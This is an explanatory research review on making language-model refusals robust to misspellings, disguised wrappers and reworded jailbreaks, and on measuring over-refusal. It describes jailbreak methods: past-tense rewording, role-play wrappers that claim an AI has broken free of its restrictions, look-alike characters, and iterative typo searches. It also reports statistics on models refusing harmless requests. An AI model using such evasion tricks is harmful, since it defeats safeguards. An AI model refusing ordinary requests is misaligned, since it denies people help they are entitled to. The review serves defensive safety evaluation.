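The average rate of unsafe responses on the four unseen forms fell from 61% to 16% in the smaller model and from 69% to 15% in the larger one. Unlike the probe and image experiments, this one shows a large improvement on input the training did not cover.

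More examples of plain refusals did not have the same effect. When the researchers increased the number of harmful training requests from 800 to 5,000 and also added helpful ones, the smaller refusal-trained model became less safe on three of the four unseen forms, while the reasoning model improved on all four.

To explain the difference, Wang, Qin and colleagues use a standard result about models that meet unfamiliar data. In simplified form, it reads:

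failure rate on new forms ≤ failure rate on training forms + distance between the two + a remainder

The distance measures how differently the model represents the two sets of requests internally. The remainder is an error that training cannot remove. A short refusal is so easy to learn that a model can do so from superficial features of plain harmful requests, which makes the first term small but may leave the distance large. In the refusal-trained model, the activations for requests in unseen forms were mixed in with those for helpful requests. After training with reasoning, the activations for almost all the harmful forms were clearly separate from those for helpful requests.

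Noise augmentation can also shorten this distance by adding training examples that resemble the new forms. Reasoning may shorten it even if developers don't know those forms in advance.

Wang, Qin and colleagues also argue that the refusal-trained models already had enough knowledge to recognize the harm. They sampled 64 responses to each request and kept the safest, which cut the smaller model's unsafe rate from 45.5% to 5.0% on the jailbreak prompts and from 92.0% to 32.0% on persuasion. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 64 attempts for 96% of requests, even if it recognized no harm.

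### Where reasoning still fails

The benefit of reasoning depends on its content. In a smaller experiment with 800 harmful requests, ordinary refusal training left 31.5% of responses to the jailbreak prompts unsafe. Reasoning without reflection or a safety score only lowered this to 30.0%. Adding reflection and the score lowered it to 11.0%, and requiring the model to base its decision on the score lowered it to 4.5%. Without this requirement, a model could describe a request as extremely harmful in its reasoning and then answer it anyway.

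Reasoning helps less when a model already has thorough safety training. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reduced unsafe responses to persuasion from 32% to 26%. Two methods that act on a model's internal activations did better, with rates of 4% and 2%. One of them, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations during training, so it is a kind of noise augmentation applied inside the model rather than to the text. These results might be a reason to test internal noise alongside typos in refusal training.

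Reasoning models can accept new instructions after training, which could help when people invent new tricks. When an automated attacker kept rewriting its requests, the 70B reasoning model gave unsafe responses to 58% of them. Many of the successful requests used invented roles and scenarios, so the researchers added a guideline about these before each request. The rate fell to 4%, while the refusal-trained model with the same guideline still gave unsafe responses to 84%. The researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attacks, so the 4% measures how well the model handles a known trick. But they didn't have to retrain the model to add the guideline, whereas noise augmentation would have required retraining.

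Early commercial models that reasoned about safety rules still answered some harmful requests when they were reworded. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, at least one of 20 past-tense rewordings worked on o1-preview for 78% of harmful requests, although many of the answers were less specific than those of other models. This figure is not comparable with the 17% and 19% in the table above, because those come from a single response to each request.

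Later work suggests one reason for such failures. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models (up to 14 billion parameters) on safety reasoning written by stronger models. The small models learned to reason in the same style but kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, the models gave safe answers more than half the time to many of the requests they had first answered unsafely. The models could refuse these requests but did not do so reliably.

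Unsafe responses also produced activations closer to those of the original model, before the safety reasoning was added. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked whichever of the eight responses was least similar to the original model by this measure. On three safety tests, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, compared with taking a single response. It also lowered mathematics scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%, and generating eight responses takes far more computing than generating one.

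None of these reasoning experiments used misspelled requests. Reasoning might help with them, because a model can spell the intended word correctly while working out what the user wants, then base its decision on that word. The decision also comes many tokens after the typo, by which point most of the disturbance had faded in David and colleagues' measurements. But the model first has to recover the right word, which gets harder as the spelling gets worse.

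## What does noisy safety training cost on clean and harmless requests?

The main drawback is likely to be more refusals of harmless requests, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The risk is greatest when developers misspell only the harmful training examples, because the model can then learn to treat typos as a reason to refuse. Misspelling harmless examples at the same rate removes that cue. But in an experiment with role-play and similar disguises, the model still refused harmless requests very often even though the harmless training examples were disguised too.

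### How typos can become a reason to refuse

A training set might contain 1,000 harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and 1,000 harmless ones, which it should answer. If a program adds typos to 40% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, the correct response to every request with typos is a refusal. A model could then get all 400 right by checking only the spelling. The table compares this set with two others.

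| Requests given typos | Refusals among requests with typos | Refusals among clean requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of harmful, no harmless | 400 of 400 (100%) | 600 of 1,600 (37.5%) |
| 40% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 400 of 500 (80%) | 600 of 1,500 (40%) |
| 40% of harmful, 40% of harmless | 400 of 800 (50%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |

In general, the odds that a request with typos calls for a refusal are:

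(harmful requests / harmless requests) × (share of harmful requests with typos / share of harmless requests with typos)

For the second set, this gives odds of 1 × 40/10, or four to one. When the two shares are equal, typos don't change the odds.

The share of requests with typos has to be the same for harmful and harmless requests, not just the number. Suppose the set had 1,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, and the program added typos to 400 of each. Half of the requests with typos would then call for refusal, compared with 27% of the clean ones. The kinds of noise also have to match. If digits replace letters mostly in harmful requests, a model can learn to refuse a harmless request that contains "d0ctor" even though it answers the same request with "doctpr".

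A model that learned this cue would not refuse every misspelled request, because its decision would also depend on the wording. Suppose it combines the evidence into a score s and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and that typos add 2 to the score. Without typos, a recipe request might score −6 and a question about killing a computer process −1. Typos would raise the chance of refusal from 0.2% to 1.8% for the recipe request and from 27% to 73% for the computer question. The extra refusals would fall mainly on harmless requests that already look slightly suspicious.

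### How many users make typos

The effect on harmless requests also depends on how often they contain typos. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check 500 messages that people had sent to a chatbot. More than 40% contained a typo, a grammatical mistake or content unrelated to the main question, so the share with typos could be much lower. David and colleagues cite the same figure for typos and grammatical noise but don't mention the unrelated content.

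*PromptSet* (2024) gives a narrower estimate for prompts written by programmers. After the researchers removed capitalized words and words with underscores, a spell-checker flagged about 17,000 possible errors. Two researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged 33% to 40% to be real typos. This implies a typo in about one prompt in eight.

Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests without typos and 20% of those with typos. If 12.5% of harmless requests have typos, it refuses 6.9% of harmless requests overall. If 40% have typos, it refuses 11%. A developer who tested only on clean requests would measure 5% in both cases.

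### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

Two widely used tests of over-refusal check whether models respond to a different false cue, alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others cover figures of speech, video games, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. The test also has 200 harmful questions, which expose models that score well on the harmless ones by answering everything. These were made by changing the harmless questions as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process becomes killing a person.

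People sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, such as refusing at first and then answering. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed alarming words in a safe setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to particular words and misses the meaning of the whole sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training. If typos also appeared mostly in harmful requests, the model would learn to treat them as a sign of harm in the same way.

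OR-Bench is larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts generated by a language model (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *FalseReject*). Researchers often use a harder subset of 1,319 prompts. Another language model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal.

None of XSTest's ten prompt types covers misspelling, and OR-Bench's prompts are probably spelled correctly because a language model wrote them. A model could therefore do well on both tests and still refuse many harmless requests with typos. Adding typos to XSTest would be a hard test, because a typo could obscure the one word that often makes a question harmless, such as "weeds" in "kill weeds".

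### A similar experiment with disguised requests

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same risk with wrappers, text that disguises a request without changing what it asks for. A wrapper might present the request as research for a thesis, dialogue for a novel or an order to an AI with no rules. If only harmful requests have wrappers in training, the model can learn to refuse because of the wrapper.

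The researchers used seven kinds of wrapper on both harmful and harmless requests. One harmless example tells the model that it has broken free of all restrictions and then asks how to reduce air pollution. The full training set had three parts:

- 250 harmful requests, each in seven wrappers (1,750 examples)
- two unwrapped versions of each harmful request (500 examples)
- 500 harmless requests, each in seven wrappers (3,500 examples)

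For each wrapped request, the model learned to write out the original request and then give the response it had given when there was no wrapper. The researchers kept all versions of a request in one group because they share an intent and should lead to the same decision.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first column of figures is the average refusal rate for harmful requests reworded in five ways: a cipher, logical appeals, misrepresentation, slang and technical terms. The second is the refusal rate on the harder OR-Bench prompts, all of which are harmless.

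| Training | Reworded harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 36.0 | 78.9 |
| Harmful examples only | 38.7 | 65.6 |
| Harmful and unwrapped harmless examples | 40.8 | 72.7 |
| Harmful and wrapped harmless examples | 43.6 | 76.0 |
| Unwrapped harmless examples, original request written out | 47.5 | 52.9 |
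| Wrapped harmless examples, original request written out | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Consistency training | 46.7 | 17.4 |

Ordinary refusal training made the model somewhat better at refusing reworded harmful requests but tripled over-refusal. Including wrapped harmless requests in the training data did not solve the over-refusal. Even when the model also wrote out the original request, it refused 69.7% of the harmless prompts, up from 25.7% before training.

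One likely reason is that matching the wrappers removes only the wrapper as a cue for refusal. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so most were probably about ordinary subjects. Alarming words would still have predicted refusal, and OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that seem alarming. Its prompts also lack these wrappers, so the results don't directly show whether the model still refused requests because of their wrappers.

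The versions trained on harmless examples also varied in how many they had, from 500 to 3,500, so the differences in their results are not purely due to wrapping. In a separate test with wrapped examples, using more harmless examples did not reliably reduce over-refusal, which was 49.1% with half as many harmless as harmful examples, 64.1% with equal numbers and 58.2% with twice as many.

### Rewarding the same decision for every version

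Consistency training, the last row of the table, adds a penalty when the model's decision changes with the wrapper. For each update, the program picks three wrapped versions of one request. Once the model has written out the original request, the program calculates a score s for each version. This score is the strength of the model's preference for the likeliest opening of a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus that for the likeliest opening of an answer, such as "Sure". A positive score means the model leans towards refusing. The program then adds this to the ordinary training loss:

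0.3 × (variance of s + anchor penalty)

The variance measures how much the three scores differ. The anchor penalty pushes their average in the right direction:

- for a harmful request, max(0, 5 − average s)
- for a harmless request, max(0, 5 + average s)

Suppose a harmless request scores −6, −4 and +1 in three wrappers. The model leans towards answering the first two versions and refusing the third. The average is −3, the variance is 8.7 and the anchor penalty is 2, so the program adds about 3.2 to the loss. If all three scores were −6, it would add nothing.

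Both parts are necessary. With the variance alone, Qwen still refused 74.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, since a model that refuses every version of a request is perfectly consistent. With the anchor alone, it refused 48.7%. Using both reduced the refusal rate to 17.4%, lower than before any further training.

The same training worked less well on two other models. The arrows show percentages before and after.

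| Model | Reworded harmful requests refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.1 → 46.7 | 25.7 → 17.4 | 10.7 → 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5 → 42.2 | 30.9 → 38.9 | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.2 → 41.4 | 16.1 → 28.5 | 13.3 → 11.4 |

For all three models, over-refusal rose on one test and fell on the other. The XSTest changes for Llama and Mistral amount to only four or five questions, but a developer who used one test could still draw the wrong conclusion about whether over-refusal had improved.

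The improvement on reworded harmful requests also depends on which model judges the responses. The figures above come from a Qwen judge, which counted only 10.2% of the original Qwen model's responses to cipher requests as refusals, while GPT-4o counted 97.7%. Without the cipher requests, the gain from consistency training is 9 points with the Qwen judge and 13 with GPT-4o, instead of the 25 in the table. Refusals of harmful requests in their original wording fell slightly, from 66.4% to 63.4% with the Qwen judge. The reduction in over-refusal is better supported, because it also appears with GPT-4o as the judge, from 23.2% to 16.6%.

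The benefit extended beyond the seven wrappers to 15 other kinds of attack, across which the success rate against Qwen fell from 48.3% to 16.8%. Developers could apply the same method to typos by grouping several spellings of each request and penalizing the model when its decision changes between them. Wu and colleagues did not test misspellings, so it is unknown whether the benefit would carry over to them.

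### Harmless examples that look harmful

If the harmless training requests never look suspicious, a model can learn to refuse based on suspicious words alone, even if typos are equally common in harmful and harmless requests. To prevent this, *FalseReject* provides about 15,000 training requests that seem harmful but are not, and another 1,100 for testing. They cover 44 sensitive topics.

To produce them, one language model wrote requests meant to look dangerous, and another judged whether they were. The program kept a request only if at least one of several models refused it and another check found it harmless. The training answers explain which reading of the request is safe, help with that reading and warn about the unsafe one.

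Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models on the FalseReject test questions. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. These models are now old, and the selection process favoured requests that models refuse, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Zhang and colleagues also report that training on the FalseReject training data substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without harming overall safety or general language ability.

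A developer could add typos to harmless requests that contain alarming words, as well as to harmful requests. Alarming words and bad spelling would then appear together in requests the model should answer, so the model would have to rely more on what the user was asking for.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how many harmless requests a model answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions when those responses began with a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and 71% when they contained only the explanation. It answered 80% when the explanations named the dangerous action.

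This reduced safety only slightly. On two sets of harmful requests, the model trained with stock refusals complied with 2% of each. The one trained on explanations alone complied with 2% and 6%, and the one whose explanations named the action complied with 4% and 5%. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. Typos could be one of these cues, so noisy refusal training may be safer with explanations specific to the request.

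### Loss of accuracy or loss of willingness

Training on noise slightly reduced accuracy on clean input in most of the speech experiments and some of the translation ones. It can also make a language model refuse more often, so evaluations should measure ability and refusal separately. Wu and colleagues measured ability with MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the figures are percentages.

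| Model and training | OR-Bench prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, no further training | 25.7 | 70.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen, ordinary refusal training | 78.9 | 67.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen, consistency training | 17.4 | 69.0 | 83.7 |
| Llama, no further training | 30.9 | 65.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama, ordinary refusal training | 75.4 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
| Llama, consistency training | 38.9 | 63.9 | 80.3 |
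| Mistral, no further training | 16.1 | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, consistency training | 28.5 | 56.6 | 57.4 |

Ordinary refusal training raised Qwen's refusal rate on the harmless prompts by 53 percentage points but lowered its mathematics score by only half a point. A developer who checked only MMLU and GSM8K would have seen little loss of capability and missed the rise in refusals.

Safety training can also make models less capable. Consistency training reduced Qwen's over-refusal but lowered its mathematics score by 5.7 points, and ordinary refusal training lowered Llama's by 11.1. The largest loss of general knowledge came from training Llama on the full set of wrapped examples without the consistency penalty, which lowered its MMLU score from 65.2% to 50.7%. Mistral, however, improved at mathematics after consistency training. These changes vary too much between models to attribute to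 the wrappers alone.

Kim and Kim's results more clearly separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability. Removing the stock refusals raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered by 32 percentage points, but lowered its average score on six ability tests only slightly, from 54.1 to 53.3.

Training on typos seems to do little damage to a model's ability. Instruction tuning with noisy requests left scores on clean questions about the same or slightly higher. David and colleagues retrained a probe with typos in both harmless and malicious messages, which did not worsen its performance on clean ones. But a probe only outputs a score, so this result doesn't show whether a language model trained the same way would become less willing to answer.

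The loss of performance on clean requests is therefore most likely to be small when harmful and harmless examples contain the same kinds of typos at the same rates, and when some harmless examples look suspicious. The proportion of refusals in the training data also has to stay low, as the past-tense experiment showed.

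## How can one tell whether a gap has closed or only moved?

The most direct test is to train a model on every family of noise except one, then test it on the family left out. If failures drop almost as much on that family as on the training families, and also drop on real misspellings, the gap has closed. Most published tests cannot show this because their test data resembles their training data. Deliberate misspellings need a separate test because people can keep trying new ones until something works.

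### Leaving out one family at a time

The design, called leave-one-family-out, needs several copies of the same model:

1. Train one copy on all the noise families except missing letters, another on all except swapped letters, and so on.
2. Train one more copy on every family.
3. Train a control copy on equally many extra examples, all spelled correctly.
4. Test every copy on the same new harmful requests: spelled correctly, with each family of noise at several strengths, and with misspellings that people really made.
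5. Do the same with harmless requests and count the refusals.

The control is necessary because extra training can help by itself. In Geirhos and colleagues' image experiments, networks trained on two distortions did better than networks trained on one, but they had also trained for twice as long. A network trained on one distortion for the longer time also improved. For refusals, the control should match the other copies in training time and proportion of refusals. If its extra examples are the same requests repeated without typos, any remaining difference comes from the spelling. A second control with newly written requests would show whether writing more requests is a better use of effort than adding typos.

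The held-out families also have to differ enough from those used in training. Mintun and colleagues trained image networks without any motion blur, but those trained on shifted and overlaid copies of images did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images. Overlaid copies look like blur, so these networks had in effect been trained on it. An adjacent-key typo is likewise a kind of letter substitution, so holding out only one of the two from training would make the model look better than it is.

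Mintun and colleagues also recommend holding back some kinds of noise for a final test, as researchers do with ordinary data. A developer who uses test results to choose better training noise is fitting the training to the kinds of noise tested, and so needs at least one other kind that played no part in the choice.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) gives a useful example of how to test different noise strengths. It applies four kinds of typo at five strengths and gives every model the same corrupted text. It then averages the results over the strengths. A test of refusals should not do this, because light noise is much more common in use than heavy noise.

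### A worked example

The results below are invented. Each figure is a percentage of 400 requests, and bold marks the family left out of training. "Wrong letters" includes adjacent-key typos, and "look-alikes" are digits and symbols used in place of letters. The last column covers harmless requests with typos, and the others show harmful requests that the model fulfilled.

| Training | Clean | Missing letters | Wrong letters | Swapped letters | Look-alikes | Natural errors | Harmless refused |
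| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control, extra clean examples | 3 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| All but missing letters | 3 | **5** | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| All but wrong letters | 3 | 4 | **6** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| All but swapped letters | 3 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| All but look-alikes | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **13** | 5 | 7 |
| All four families | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

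Training on the other three families cut failures on missing letters from 10% to 5%. Training on missing letters as well cut them to 4%. The share of the benefit that carried over is:

(control − family left out) / (control − all four families) = (10 − 5) / (10 − 4) = 83%

The same calculation gives 71% for wrong letters, 100% for swapped letters and 11% for look-alikes.

With 400 requests, the fall from 10% to 5% is a fall from 40 failures to 20. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

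0.10 − 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.05 ± 0.036

The true fall is therefore probably between 1.4 and 8.6 points. This formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, but using the same requests for both models usually gives a narrower interval. If all 20 remaining failures were among the original 40, the interval would be 2.9 to 7.1 points. Neither interval accounts for chance variation in training, so the developer should train each copy several times with different random settings.

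For look-alikes, the model that never trained on them fails 8 points more often than the model that did, with an interval of about 4 to 12 points. Noise training closed most of the gap for typing slips but left it open for look-alikes. Failures on natural errors also fell, from 9% to 5%, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only a point, which could be chance. If those refusals had risen from 6% to 20%, the model might just have learned to refuse misspelled requests.

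A developer who trained and tested on all four families would see only the first and last rows. The average failure rate on the four families would fall from 11% to about 4%, and the problem with look-alikes would not show. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) tests this way, matching the evaluation noise to the training noise. Averaging the bold figures would also hide the problem, because their mean of 7% looks like a solid improvement on 11%.

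### Why random splits flatter a classifier

Many developers randomly split one collection of examples into a training set and a test set. With noisy data, this can put one misspelling of a request in the training set and another misspelling of the same request in the test set. Keeping all versions of a request in the same set prevents this, but the two sets still share the style of the original collection.

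Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. The prompts came from 18 datasets, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A probe could label every prompt in those 11 datasets correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from. A classifier using features of the model's activations identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

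Fomin scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. With a random split, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the rest and testing it on the held-out one, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

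David and colleagues found the same weakness across 29 datasets. Their last-token probe had an AUC of 0.998 with random splits. Before they added any typos, their five types of probe had average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets left out of training. All five flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations in one collection about using software tools.

Leaving out one dataset can still be too lenient a test if a similar one stays in training. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of plain harmful requests when training left out one of the two collections of such requests at a time, but only 44.6% when it left out both. Fomin also tried seven possible fixes, such as giving small datasets more weight, but none raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

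Guard models can have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts also presented requests in professional settings, which probably made them harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

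Good results on an attack family left out of training also need checking. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks with no false alarms. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. The detector may have learned to recognize prompts from that pool and flag everything else, which would cause false alarms on new kinds of harmless prompts. A typo test should therefore also use harmless requests from a new source.

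### Users who keep trying

Ordinary users make typos by accident and usually send a request once. The relevant measure for them is the average failure rate, weighted by how often each kind of typo occurs. Someone seeking a harmful answer needs only one spelling to work, and David and colleagues found that random typos can be enough.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

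1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

If the failure rate falls to a tenth, a user needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps if each attempt is slow or the service blocks accounts after repeated harmful requests, but it makes little difference against a program that can send thousands of requests unnoticed.

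Some requests are much easier to get answered than others, so real attempts are not independent. Suppose one request in ten has a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other nine never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is 2%, but 100 attempts would get answers to only about 10% of requests, compared with 87% if every request had a 2% chance per attempt.

Noise training can look more effective than it is when failures are concentrated in a small share of requests. Suppose only 10% of requests are vulnerable, and each attempt on one of them has an independent 20% chance of success. If training cut that chance to 2%, the average failure rate would fall by 90%, from 2% to 0.2%. But at least one of 100 attempts would still succeed on 87% of the vulnerable requests, or 8.7% of all requests, compared with 10% before training.

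Users who learn from their failures can do better than the formula suggests. In the invented matrix, the model trained without look-alikes fails on 6.25% of attempts if the user picks one of the four families at random each time. Over ten independent attempts, the user would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. A user who had noticed that look-alikes work best could use them every time, raising the chance to 13% per attempt and 75% over ten. But resending the same text to a model that always gives the same answer doesn't improve the user's chances.

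Measuring the effect of repeated attempts is safer than calculating it from an average. A developer can make 100 noisy versions of each request and report the share of requests that the model answers at least once within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends trying at least 10,000 random choices of noise for each example.

The guide also recommends counting an example as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. If look-alike characters and missing letters each get answers to 10% of requests, reporting only the worse family gives a failure rate of 10%. But if they work on different requests, a user who tries both gets answers to 20%.

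### Random and crafted noise in speech

A user may also search for noise that exploits a particular model's weaknesses. In speech recognition, such noise can have very different effects from random noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared Whisper with a recognizer trained only on LibriSpeech audiobooks. They added either random hiss as powerful as the speech or noise one ten-thousandth as powerful, crafted by a program with full access to the recognizer under attack. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

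| Recognizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Crafted noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech recognizer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 |

Whisper small, which is similar in size to the LibriSpeech recognizer, made far fewer errors than that recognizer in random noise but almost as many in crafted noise. Whisper's varied training data had therefore made it more robust to random noise but hardly more robust to crafted noise. Whisper large did better on both, but faint crafted noise still caused slightly more errors than random noise 10,000 times as powerful.

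Adding random hiss to each recording before transcription partly protected against crafted noise. For Whisper base, it cut the error rate under somewhat stronger crafted noise from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

Later work found that training on ordinary noise can help a little against attacks. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four recognizers with and without background noise, echo and speed changes. They then crafted noise to make each recognizer output a sentence of their choice. Noise training lowered the attack's success rate from 88.3% to 74.0% on one recognizer and from 98.3% to 96.0% on another, but the rate stayed at 100% on the other two. The two that improved were also the ones whose errors in ordinary noise had fallen most.

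Denoisers have the same weakness. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) shows that crafted noise too faint for people to notice can make four leading denoisers output unintelligible speech. Attacks have also become easier to reuse. Olivier and Raj mostly had to craft new noise for each recording, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes later attacks in which a single short sound can stop Whisper from transcribing any speech that follows. People can share a successful spelling trick in the same way.

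Training on crafted noise works much better. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) trained three speech models so that crafted noise changed their internal activations as little as possible. They tested the models on four classification tasks and counted an answer as correct only if it survived all four attacks. Average accuracy under attack rose by about 50 points, while accuracy on clean speech fell by about 3. One model's accuracy under attack at identifying the purpose of a spoken command rose from 2.7% to 66.7%. These classification tasks resemble refusal more than transcription does. However, the attacks kept to the same loudness limit as the training noise, so the results do not show how the models would handle other kinds of crafted noise.

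Misspellings are easier to craft than adversarial audio, because a user can try one, read the answer and try again without access to the model's internals. A developer can imitate this with a program that misspells one word at a time, keeps the changes that make refusal less likely and stops after a fixed number of attempts. The developer has to rerun the search after each round of training, because spellings that worked on the old model test only whether the new one has learned to handle them. The search should also include kinds of misspelling left out of training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that existing defences for image classifiers gave little protection against kinds of attack they had not been trained to resist.
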